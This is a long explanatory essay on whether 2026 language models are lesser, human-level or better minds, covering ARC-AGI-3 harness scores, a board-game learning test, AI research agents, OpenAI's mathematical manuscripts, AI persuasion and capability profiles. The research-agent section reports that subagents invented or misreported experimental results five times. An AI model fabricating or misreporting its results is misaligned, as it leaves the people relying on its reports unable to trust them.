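| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

A model that finished every level just within the limit would score 4%, so the result in March meant that Opus 4.6 had finished almost none of them. This gave the sceptics a very clear example of models that could write software and answer graduate-level science questions but could not work out a simple game that some members of the public could finish in minutes.

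### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all companies' models alike. After each move, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own products. It preserves the reasoning between moves and replaces older parts of a long record with a summary, a process called compaction.

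OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under that harness. When OpenAI's researchers preserved the model's reasoning between moves and switched on compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. They inferred that much of its apparent confusion came from the test's settings, which made it interpret the game afresh at every move. They recommend testing models with the settings that customers use.

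ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of special harnesses, because a score achieved with a harness full of game-playing strategy partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. In one game described in *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the public games. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it will publish results from both harnesses, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard one.

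The standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had used the adapter. On the standard score, Astra got 62.7% and Sol got 7.8%.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. Human testers remember what they were thinking one move ago, and the adapter gives a model something similar without telling it how to play. Astra's scores support this view, since they suggest that its main difficulty with the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, including the setting with no extended reasoning. With the standard harness,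 its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

With the adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves even after models learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that they did not. It now describes the pattern as almost all-or-nothing, because once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

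The 99.9% run was expensive. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its testers around $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. On these games, Astra's mind is at least as good as the typical tester's, but it is not yet the cheap labour assumed in the argument about fast human-level minds.

The two organisations also disagree about what the result implies for general intelligence. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said that the model saturates the benchmark and quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on it. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. A long-standing worry is that a company could train a model on huge numbers of invented games, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data. Testing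 on unfamiliar private games makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

### Learning over many attempts

Most of the ARC games take a person only a few minutes, so they do not test the slower learning that people do in a job. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a longer test using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game with 21 objectives. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played its opening section up to 30 times. They had the rulebook and could keep notes, but their scores did not improve and stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert completed.

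The detailed results seemed to count against the idea that the models are fast human-level minds. A player who accumulates fatigue loses cards and eventually has to end the day. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and random play took 3.5. The models also tried few of the possible decks, even though most of their attempts did not count towards the score. Thirty playthroughs would take a person between 60 and 120 hours, and most people would expect to improve in that time.

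By autumn, part of this finding was out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that when Astra arrived, frontier models began to score above the median human on average and occasionally to match the best human. Epoch AI found that Astra scored perfectly on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI considered the tactic legitimate, and its best human player had used it too, but it then banned the card so that the game would again test a range of skills.

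Models have improved less at learning from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two or three more. In earlier experiments, increasing the number to 18 added little. An outside auditor argued that the way the test handles notes and summaries holds models back, and Epoch AI accepts that models could probably learn more with a better setup. Epoch AI also measured learning differently for people, so we can't use these gains to judge how far models are behind them. A model can clearly learn something over repeated attempts, but only through its notes, because its weights never change.

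### Research that its own authors rejected

The best recent evidence for the lesser-mind view comes from research, where the solver has no set score to maximise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from the data a model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and access to specialised chips (GPUs) for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

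The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, with human help only on matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Sceptics should therefore also stop citing an inability to carry out a long technical project unaided as an example.

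But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, and then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after about five hours. The other ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and decided to write a paper arguing that no such solution existed, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

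Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This fits a success-time curve that flattens early. A human researcher working at the agents' speed would have had the equivalent of months to start again. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the main result, though they think more reasoning at each step might have helped.

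The experiment also bears on Marcus's concern about reliability. Assistants working under the main agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agents, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. On other tests, the same researchers have found that frontier models complete more tasks than before but are still poor at judging whether they have completed one, which limits what they can gain from retries.

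To see whether the agents' software was the problem, the researchers repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model used a more realistic dataset but ran the same kind of weak experiments, and it ran out of budget in just over two days. But two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The paper discloses that its core team included people known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The human standard was also high, since most people could not have written an acceptable paper either. The results support the view that these agents were lesser minds than specialists at this kind of research.

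Evidence on other weaknesses is thinner. Kirgis and colleagues note that models had still not mastered SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, even though they scored close to the maximum on far more technical tests. They connect this to a habit of accepting the premise of a request. Spatial reasoning is a less convincing example of a weakness than it was. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports Google's claim that its new model scored 87% on a test of reasoning about the physical world. LeCun could reasonably answer that scoring well on such a test is far from being able to handle real objects.

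### Whether the gap was ever a difference in kind

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 under the same conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Defenders of language models say that a gap which closes so quickly was never a difference in kind, and the history of the ARC tests gives them some support. If sceptics choose each new test from whatever current models fail, they will always have an example, so predictions made in advance deserve more weight. ARC Prize made such a prediction about the number of moves, and it was wrong.

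Still, rapid progress from one model to the next does not show that the older model was merely slow. Opus 4.6 could not have become Astra by running on faster chips, because Astra is a different network with different training. On these games Astra is a better mind, because it solves levels that Opus 4.6 could not finish. The sceptics were therefore right about the models of March 2026, but anyone who inferred that no language model would ever master such games was wrong.

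GPT-5.6 Sol is harder for this view to explain, because its score nearly tripled while its weights stayed the same. The software around the model had caused part of what looked like a limit of the mind. A low score is good evidence of a model's limits only after people have seriously tried to raise the score, as Kirgis and colleagues did with several rounds of changes to their agents' instructions and tools.

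Their result may not last either. Both models they tested are older than Astra, and the paper cites the board-game finding from July as supporting evidence. But progress on games may not predict progress on research, because games provide a clear score to train on. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide a similar signal for research, since the agents' own reviewers correctly refused to accept any draft. But both papers were poor, so nobody yet knows whether those reviewers would recognise a good one.

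## The view that language models are already better minds in some fields

In 2026 language models solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Some observers take this as evidence that models are already better minds than ours, at least in a few fields. Models don't have to be good at everything for this to be true, since a mind could be better than ours at mathematics and still be bad at running a shop, but the results must come from more than speed. Supporters of this view usually start with how much text a model was trained on.

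### Reading more than any person could

Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 250,000 years to get through it. So far this is only a difference in speed, because Vinge's prisoner, at a million times human speed, would finish in about three months of outside time.

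But the prisoner would forget most of the early books long before reaching the last. They could look things up again in the library, but only if they knew what to look for. Forgetting would therefore matter if a proof needed a theorem from a field they last studied 100,000 years ago and had no reason to think of.

Since at least 2023, some people have used "wide" and "tall" for two kinds of superintelligence. A wide mind has studied every subject, though it may be no better than a good student in any of them, while a tall mind does one thing better than anyone ever has, as a chess engine does. Critics reply that only height is intelligence and that breadth is just access to resources. Defenders of breadth answer that some problems stay unsolved because they need ideas from distant fields, and nobody with doctoral training in chemistry, biology and mathematics is working on them. Height and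 breadth are hard to separate completely, because advanced ideas in one subject usually depend on a lot of knowledge from others.

A reader's comment on an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, which Asia Times reprinted, gives an example from mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on Gerhard Frey's observation that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a peculiar elliptic curve, an object from a different part of mathematics. Such connections are rare and very productive, but someone has to notice them first, and most mathematicians know only vaguely what is happening in nearby subfields.

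Frey was a person, and two specialists can also connect their fields by talking to each other. But a thousand subfields make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, and specialists can discuss only a small share of them. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* argued that the scientific community can't absorb, or even be aware of, most of what it produces. If that is right, speeding up every specialist would mostly produce more unread papers. Breadth is a form of speed when a person could do the same job with a library and a list of things to look up, but it is closer to quality when the answer depends on a connection nobody would have thought to look for.

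### Why so much knowledge produced so few discoveries

If breadth of knowledge is such an advantage, models should have started making discoveries as soon as they had been trained on so much text. GPT-4 could recall a great deal of science and medicine in 2023, but for years it and its successors made very few discoveries by connecting different parts of that knowledge. A person who remembered a tenth as much would surely have made some.

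Part of the explanation may be that a model recalls what the text in front of it brings up. People keep thinking about a problem in the shower, while a model does nothing between conversations, so it connects two ideas only if a prompt leads it to both. Most connections are also worthless, and a model that could not tell which were good would have had to give people thousands to check. Long reasoning and automatic proof checkers reduced both problems, which may be why discoveries came first in mathematics.

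Imitating mathematicians probably also held models back, since mathematicians usually write that an open problem is open and don't try to solve it there. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a prompt that OpenAI used for its recent mathematical results. In it, OpenAI told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* recounts how OpenAI's internal models first found solutions to ten problems listed as open, mainly through deep searches of the literature. When Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, announced this, many people thought he was claiming new proofs, and a public row followed. He has since counted more than ten solutions that are new and good enough for academic journals.

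Smith's essay describes a similar progression with the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. AI tools helped get about 100 of them marked as solved within a few months, mostly by finding or combining existing results. The mathematician Terence Tao remarked that people would never go through all thousand problems to find the dozen easiest, which is roughly what the AI systems were doing. This is a real advantage, but it comes from being able to keep working through a large number of problems, and the first ones solved this way are those that few people had seriously tried.

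### Problems with answers and problems without

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

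The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, because many of the original FrontierMath problems contained errors. The corrections make little difference to the comparison. Even if two-fifths of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 8% on the answerable problems.

The specialists who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model surpasses all mathematicians. Astra's score does suggest that one system can work at a high level across many fields, solving problems that specialists set in each, which probably no individual mathematician could do.

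Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a harder test of 68 problems that nobody had solved. Astra solved two of them within a fixed budget. This 3% success rate is little evidence that Astra's mind is better than mathematicians' minds in the way that human minds are better than dogs'.

Humans score zero on a list of open problems partly because a problem comes off the list as soon as somebody solves it. A machine with the same average ability as people, but different blind spots, would probably solve a few of the problems that remain. A handful of successes is therefore weak evidence of a better mind, though hundreds would be harder to dismiss.

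### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. The accompanying post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), presented the release as an effort to advance human knowledge. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and said the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much insight.

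The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers. Its nontrivial zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, over 160 years old, is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the edges that get thinner further up the strip. The model's 199-page proof rules them out beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, a quarter of the strip in total. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis would lower that bound to roughly the square root of *x*.

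Errors turned up quickly elsewhere in the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

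Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* put it at about a third in November. Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had done this for the collection. They had few worries about the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

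Number theorists have since worked through that proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one of them, Jared Duker Lichtman, calling the proof by far the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics. The proof connects existing concepts, although mathematicians had expected a proof of this kind to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the model used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

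A second surprise came later in October, when OpenAI announced that its system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis and that Lean had verified the proof, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve certain problems, such as deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once, grows exponentially with the size of the problem, whatever method one uses. Hundreds of papers rely on it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis have joined the group that will examine the result.

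### Whether speed could explain the proofs

A problem can stay open for decades because people are solving it slowly, rather than because the human success-time curve has gone flat. In that case, extra speed would help. Suppose a field has a 50% chance of solving a problem in any given century. The chance that the problem is still open after 30 years is 81%, but the same field running a thousand times faster would have a 50% chance of solving it in about five weeks.

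The age of a problem also exaggerates how long people have had a real chance of solving it. The Riemann hypothesis is over 160 years old, but the new result relies partly on techniques from mathematicians who are still working today, so those techniques were not available for most of that time. Similar doubts arose in August, when OpenAI published ten results from Astra and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. People were still making progress in other areas too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone result while rumours spread of an AI proof of a major problem in their field.

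Leech and colleagues guess that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a person thinks in words at 150 a minute, 1 million tokens correspond to about two working weeks of thought, and 20 million to about 1,700 hours, or nearly a working year. Specialists have surely spent more time than that on most famous problems, so by this rough measure the model achieved more per hour of thought.

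But the failed attempts also used computation. OpenAI posed about 17 problems for every one that the model is said to have fully solved. If each failure used as much computation as a success, a full solution took the equivalent of between eight months and 17 years of human thought. A few specialists could put that much thought into a problem over their careers. Fast thinking at a good human level, spread over thousands of problems, might therefore explain many of the solutions. The estimate is crude because much human thought isn't in words and the token counts are guesses.

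Repeated attempts with a checker could also explain some of the success, but how much depends on facts that outsiders can't confirm. OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. Even a single agent can try and discard many approaches in three hours. Willison (2026) pointed out that, for the August results, OpenAI gave the cost of its successes but didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

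Some of the biggest results took far more work. The zeta result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking. Such a swarm resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence more than a single better mind.

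Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, said before the October release that AI systems had risen within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of an experienced mathematician and then a top researcher. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* relays his account from Sky News. If he is right, the model could have achieved a great deal without any ability that the best humans lack, by performing like a top researcher who had read everything, worked very fast and never got bored.

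The Exponential Time Hypothesis is harder to explain in this way. Most experts believed it, so faster versions of them would probably have spent much of their extra time trying to prove it or building on it. Some would eventually have tried to refute it, but a mind not committed to its field's assumptions has an advantage that speed alone doesn't provide.

If most of the October proofs are correct, no single mathematician could match them within a working life. That would make the model a better mind than any individual at proving theorems, whatever mix of reading, speed and insight produced the proofs. Whether it is better than the whole profession is still unsettled, and proving theorems is only part of what mathematicians do. People chose the 4,000 problems, and nobody has yet shown that a model is better than people at deciding which conjectures are worth making.

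### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion by what people believe or do afterwards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Beating experts is much better evidence than beating ordinary volunteers would be. But debaters train to win over judges under set rules, so a champion may not be the person best able to change a stranger's mind. The donation result is less open to this objection, because canvassers raise money for a living.

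Speed plays a different part here than in mathematics, because a conversation is limited by the listener's patience, which lasts minutes rather than decades. A model can recall evidence on almost any subject and write a full reply in seconds, while a person has to rely on whatever comes to mind. A debater with a day to research each reply might do just as well. If so, the model's advantage would come from speed and breadth, but it would still be decisive, because listeners won't wait a day for an answer.

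Researchers could test this by giving the human experts a search engine and unlimited time for each message. If the gap closed, models would be weakly superhuman persuaders. If it stayed, the researchers would have found something that works on people but that skilled persuaders had missed. That would be more surprising than the same finding is in mathematics, since humans have been practising persuasion on one another for as long as they have had language.

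### Claims that superintelligence has arrived

Noah Smith argues that AI is already superintelligent. Computers had superhuman memory and speed long before language models, he writes, and language models added roughly human-level language, pattern recognition and conceptual reasoning. A system that combines these abilities can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its conclusions, which no person can do. Smith does not think its weaknesses disqualify it. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and his rabbit hears better than he does, but nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

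One of his examples is a project that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The system tested 6,000 combinations in each round. A human researcher might manage 20 to 30 in a good month, so a single round would take them 17 to 25 years. The advantage in this case came from testing more combinations, which was possible largely because of the laboratory's machines.

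Smith's claim is therefore compatible with the view that models are human-level minds run fast. He suspects that AI may never have much better judgement and taste than the most thoughtful people, because humans may already be close to the limit of what anyone can extract from sparse information. Mathematics was his main exception, and he wrote before the October release that he would be surprised if AI did not achieve superhuman reasoning there.

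Outperforming people in mathematics and persuasion would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority across many very general domains. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short of specialists even in research on AI. Sceptics also point out that a scientist should be able to tell a superintelligent assistant to do the whole job, yet scientists who use these systems still spend months working alongside them.

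In a later essay on his blog, Noahpinion, Smith asks why so little has changed. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks that superintelligence has arrived and that most people missed it because it "turned out to be kind of incremental". Employment has not been disrupted much, and productivity growth has been good but not remarkable. These modest economic effects are weak evidence against a better mind in mathematics, because new theorems do little for hotels or building sites, at least at first. One of the October manuscripts, for example, gives a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers, a calculation that uses much of the world's computing power. The number of steps grows as *n* to the power 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

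## The view that a capability profile should replace both labels

Calling language models human-level, lesser or better minds places them on a single scale of intelligence. Some philosophers deny that such a scale exists. If they are right, asking whether a model is smarter than a person is like asking whether Canada is bigger than Brazil without saying whether size means area or population. These philosophers would drop both of Vinge's labels and describe a model by its capability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability.

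### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings on one line from less to more intelligent. Their summary of the paper illustrates the model with a familiar ranking of animals that rises from nematodes through frogs, cats and apes to humans. People who apply the model to machines expect three stages. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, ranks below people even when it beats them at its one task, because it can do so little else. AGI roughly matches people, and superintelligence exceeds them in nearly every field. Predictions of exponential growth in intelligence often rely on the same model, since a growth curve needs a single quantity to plot.

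Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human-level" is a shifting standard, because people stopped treating chess as a peak of human intellect once computers had mastered it. They also consider it vague. A researcher could list every type of mental task, give each a weight and calculate a system's overall score, but another researcher's equally plausible formula would give a very different score. They call the standard arguably unprincipled too, because it favours whatever our species does well. People learn languages easily but have a small working memory and are slow at arithmetic. Apes presumably also have general intelligence, so it is not obvious why humans should be the benchmark.

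The charge of human bias matters least for Vinge's distinction, which deliberately compares machines with people. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine could outwit the people controlling it has a good reason to measure it against human abilities. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. Others still find the term usable. According to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues answer yes.

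A doubt about whether general intelligence is a single thing underlies the vagueness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Humans do badly in most possible environments, such as the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and cannot sense electric fields in water. There is no neutral way to decide which goals and environments should count, or how much.

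A single scale would be easier to defend if one underlying ability produced success in every field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt this even for people, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that humans have a variety of more specific aptitudes. But the psychologist Charles Spearman found some evidence for such an ability in 1904, when he noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. When scores rise and fall together, most ways of weighting them produce similar rankings, which may be why a single scale seems natural for people. The case against using that scale for machines needs only the weaker premise that abilities that go together in humans may not do so in a system built and trained differently.

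### Savants and strangers

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls current language models savant systems because they combine extraordinary abilities with serious deficits. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user believes. Schneider considers them general intelligences because they work across many subjects and kinds of input, but not strict AGI, by which she means a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's.

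Schneider also doubts that language models will ever become strict AGI. Developers would have to repair a model's weaknesses and then reduce its strengths to the human level, and they have no reason to weaken a product to satisfy a definition. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent without passing through a human-like stage. If so, no language model will ever be weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, because by the time it catches up with people in its worst subjects, it will be far ahead of them in its best.

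Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that models need not pass through a human-like stage. They also argue that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. A hiker who reaches a summit must have passed the three-quarter mark, whichever path they took. If intelligence were on a linear scale, a machine would likewise have to pass the overall human level at some point, whatever its mix of strengths and weaknesses.

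They suggest asking how much a mind resembles ours. They call intelligence familiar if it works like typical human intelligence and strange if it doesn't. In *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel credited the idea to Chilson, then his doctoral student. A mind is outwardly familiar if it behaves as a person would, and inwardly familiar if the same mechanisms produce the behaviour. A language model trained on human writing can be outwardly familiar in conversation and still be very strange inside. A strange mind may be good or bad at any given task.

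### What errors and high scores prove

If intelligence were one quantity, a mistake that no person would make could show that a machine was far below us. Critics of image-recognition programs have argued this way from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but the program mislabels them. They concluded that the program had never learned what the label meant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently to patterns in the image that people cannot see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody takes that as proof that we lack general intelligence.

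The argument also applies to high scores. A person's score on IQ puzzles may indicate wider abilities because these abilities tend to go together in people. A language model can score above the human average without having those wider abilities. Neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent result is therefore enough to judge a system's overall competence.

The ARC-AGI-3 games support both halves of this argument, since Claude Opus 4.6 could write software but failed them, and ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI for mastering them. But "strange intelligence" could become an excuse for any failure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel guard against this by limiting their claim to failures on one task or a small range of tasks, so widespread failures would still count against a model. Errors can also be harmful whatever they imply about intelligence, so a lawyer who relies on a model, for example,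 needs to know how often it invents a case.

### Ladders, frontiers and stars

Kevin Kelly criticized the idea of a single scale of intelligence in 2017, before modern language models existed. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he compared it to the discredited picture of evolution as a ladder. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. He concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

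The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment on office work with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On work such as developing and launching a product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. In another task, the consultants had to analyse a business by combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Of those working without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that used it.

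The researchers designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail at it, so we can't infer from the result how common such tasks were. They also measured people using a model rather than the model alone, and some of the drop may have come from consultants trusting bad advice. But the tasks seemed similarly difficult to people, and it wasn't obvious which side of the frontier each was on.

People disagree about whether the frontier will become smoother. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, contrasts two drawings. In one, AI is an irregular blob that grows until it covers the whole circle of human ability. In the other, by the data scientist Colin Fraser, AI is a star whose spikes lengthen while the gaps between them stay deep. Fraser then redrew human ability as a star too, because evolution made us good at some things and bad at others. The essay gave the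 ARC-AGI-3 games as an example of a deep gap, but Astra closed that gap within ten months. This is evidence against treating any particular gap as permanent, though new tests may keep revealing others.

### How the weights decide

Suppose we score three abilities out of ten, and a typical person gets (5, 5, 5) while a model gets (9, 8, 2). With equal weights, the model's overall score is about 6.3, ahead of the person's 5. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the model gets 1.8 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 4.6 and falls behind the person, who still gets 5. If the first two abilities always have equal weights, the model stays ahead until the third counts for about 54% of the total weight.

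A weighted average is only one way to combine the scores. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, penalises a single low score more heavily. In a job where one failure ruins the whole result, only the lowest score may matter.

| Way of combining the scores | Person (5, 5, 5) | Model (9, 8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 6.3 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 5 | 4.6 |
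| Geometric mean | 5 | 5.2 |
| Lowest score only | 5 | 2 |

Each method could be right for some purpose. An employer who knows what a job involves can choose sensible weights for it, but no particular job determines the weights for intelligence in general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A total of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. If that ability made up half of the total and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%.

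Counting how many abilities each side wins doesn't solve the problem either. The model beats the person by two abilities to one. A second model that scores (4, 9, 3) would beat the first model by two to one but lose to the person by two to one, so each of the three would beat one rival and lose to the other. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses such cycles in AI benchmarks, where they correspond to a well-known paradox of majority voting. It also discusses conditions that rule the cycles out, but the scores of people and machines need not meet them.

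### Better at everything

Comparing two minds doesn't require weighting their different abilities if one mind is better at all of them. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point in reply to Kelly in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but Felten wrote that every major league centre fielder is far better at it than he is because they all surpass him in each skill.

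One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. It then comes out ahead overall however the abilities are weighted, as long as every weight is positive. If each system is better at something, which one comes out ahead depends on the weights, so the two are not comparable overall. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

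Partial orders can still rank many real systems. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, so no weighting of the abilities could put GPT-4 ahead. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) likewise found that AI systems had broadly similar profiles and differed mainly in overall level. Comparing models with one another may therefore be much easier than comparing any of them with people.

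On this approach, "strongly superhuman" still has a clear meaning: better than humans at every ability, and not only faster. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties and includes such a profile for a hypothetical system that outperforms the best person in the human sample on all ten. A system like the invented (9, 8, 2) model would be neither strongly nor weakly superhuman, but it would not be a lesser mind overall.

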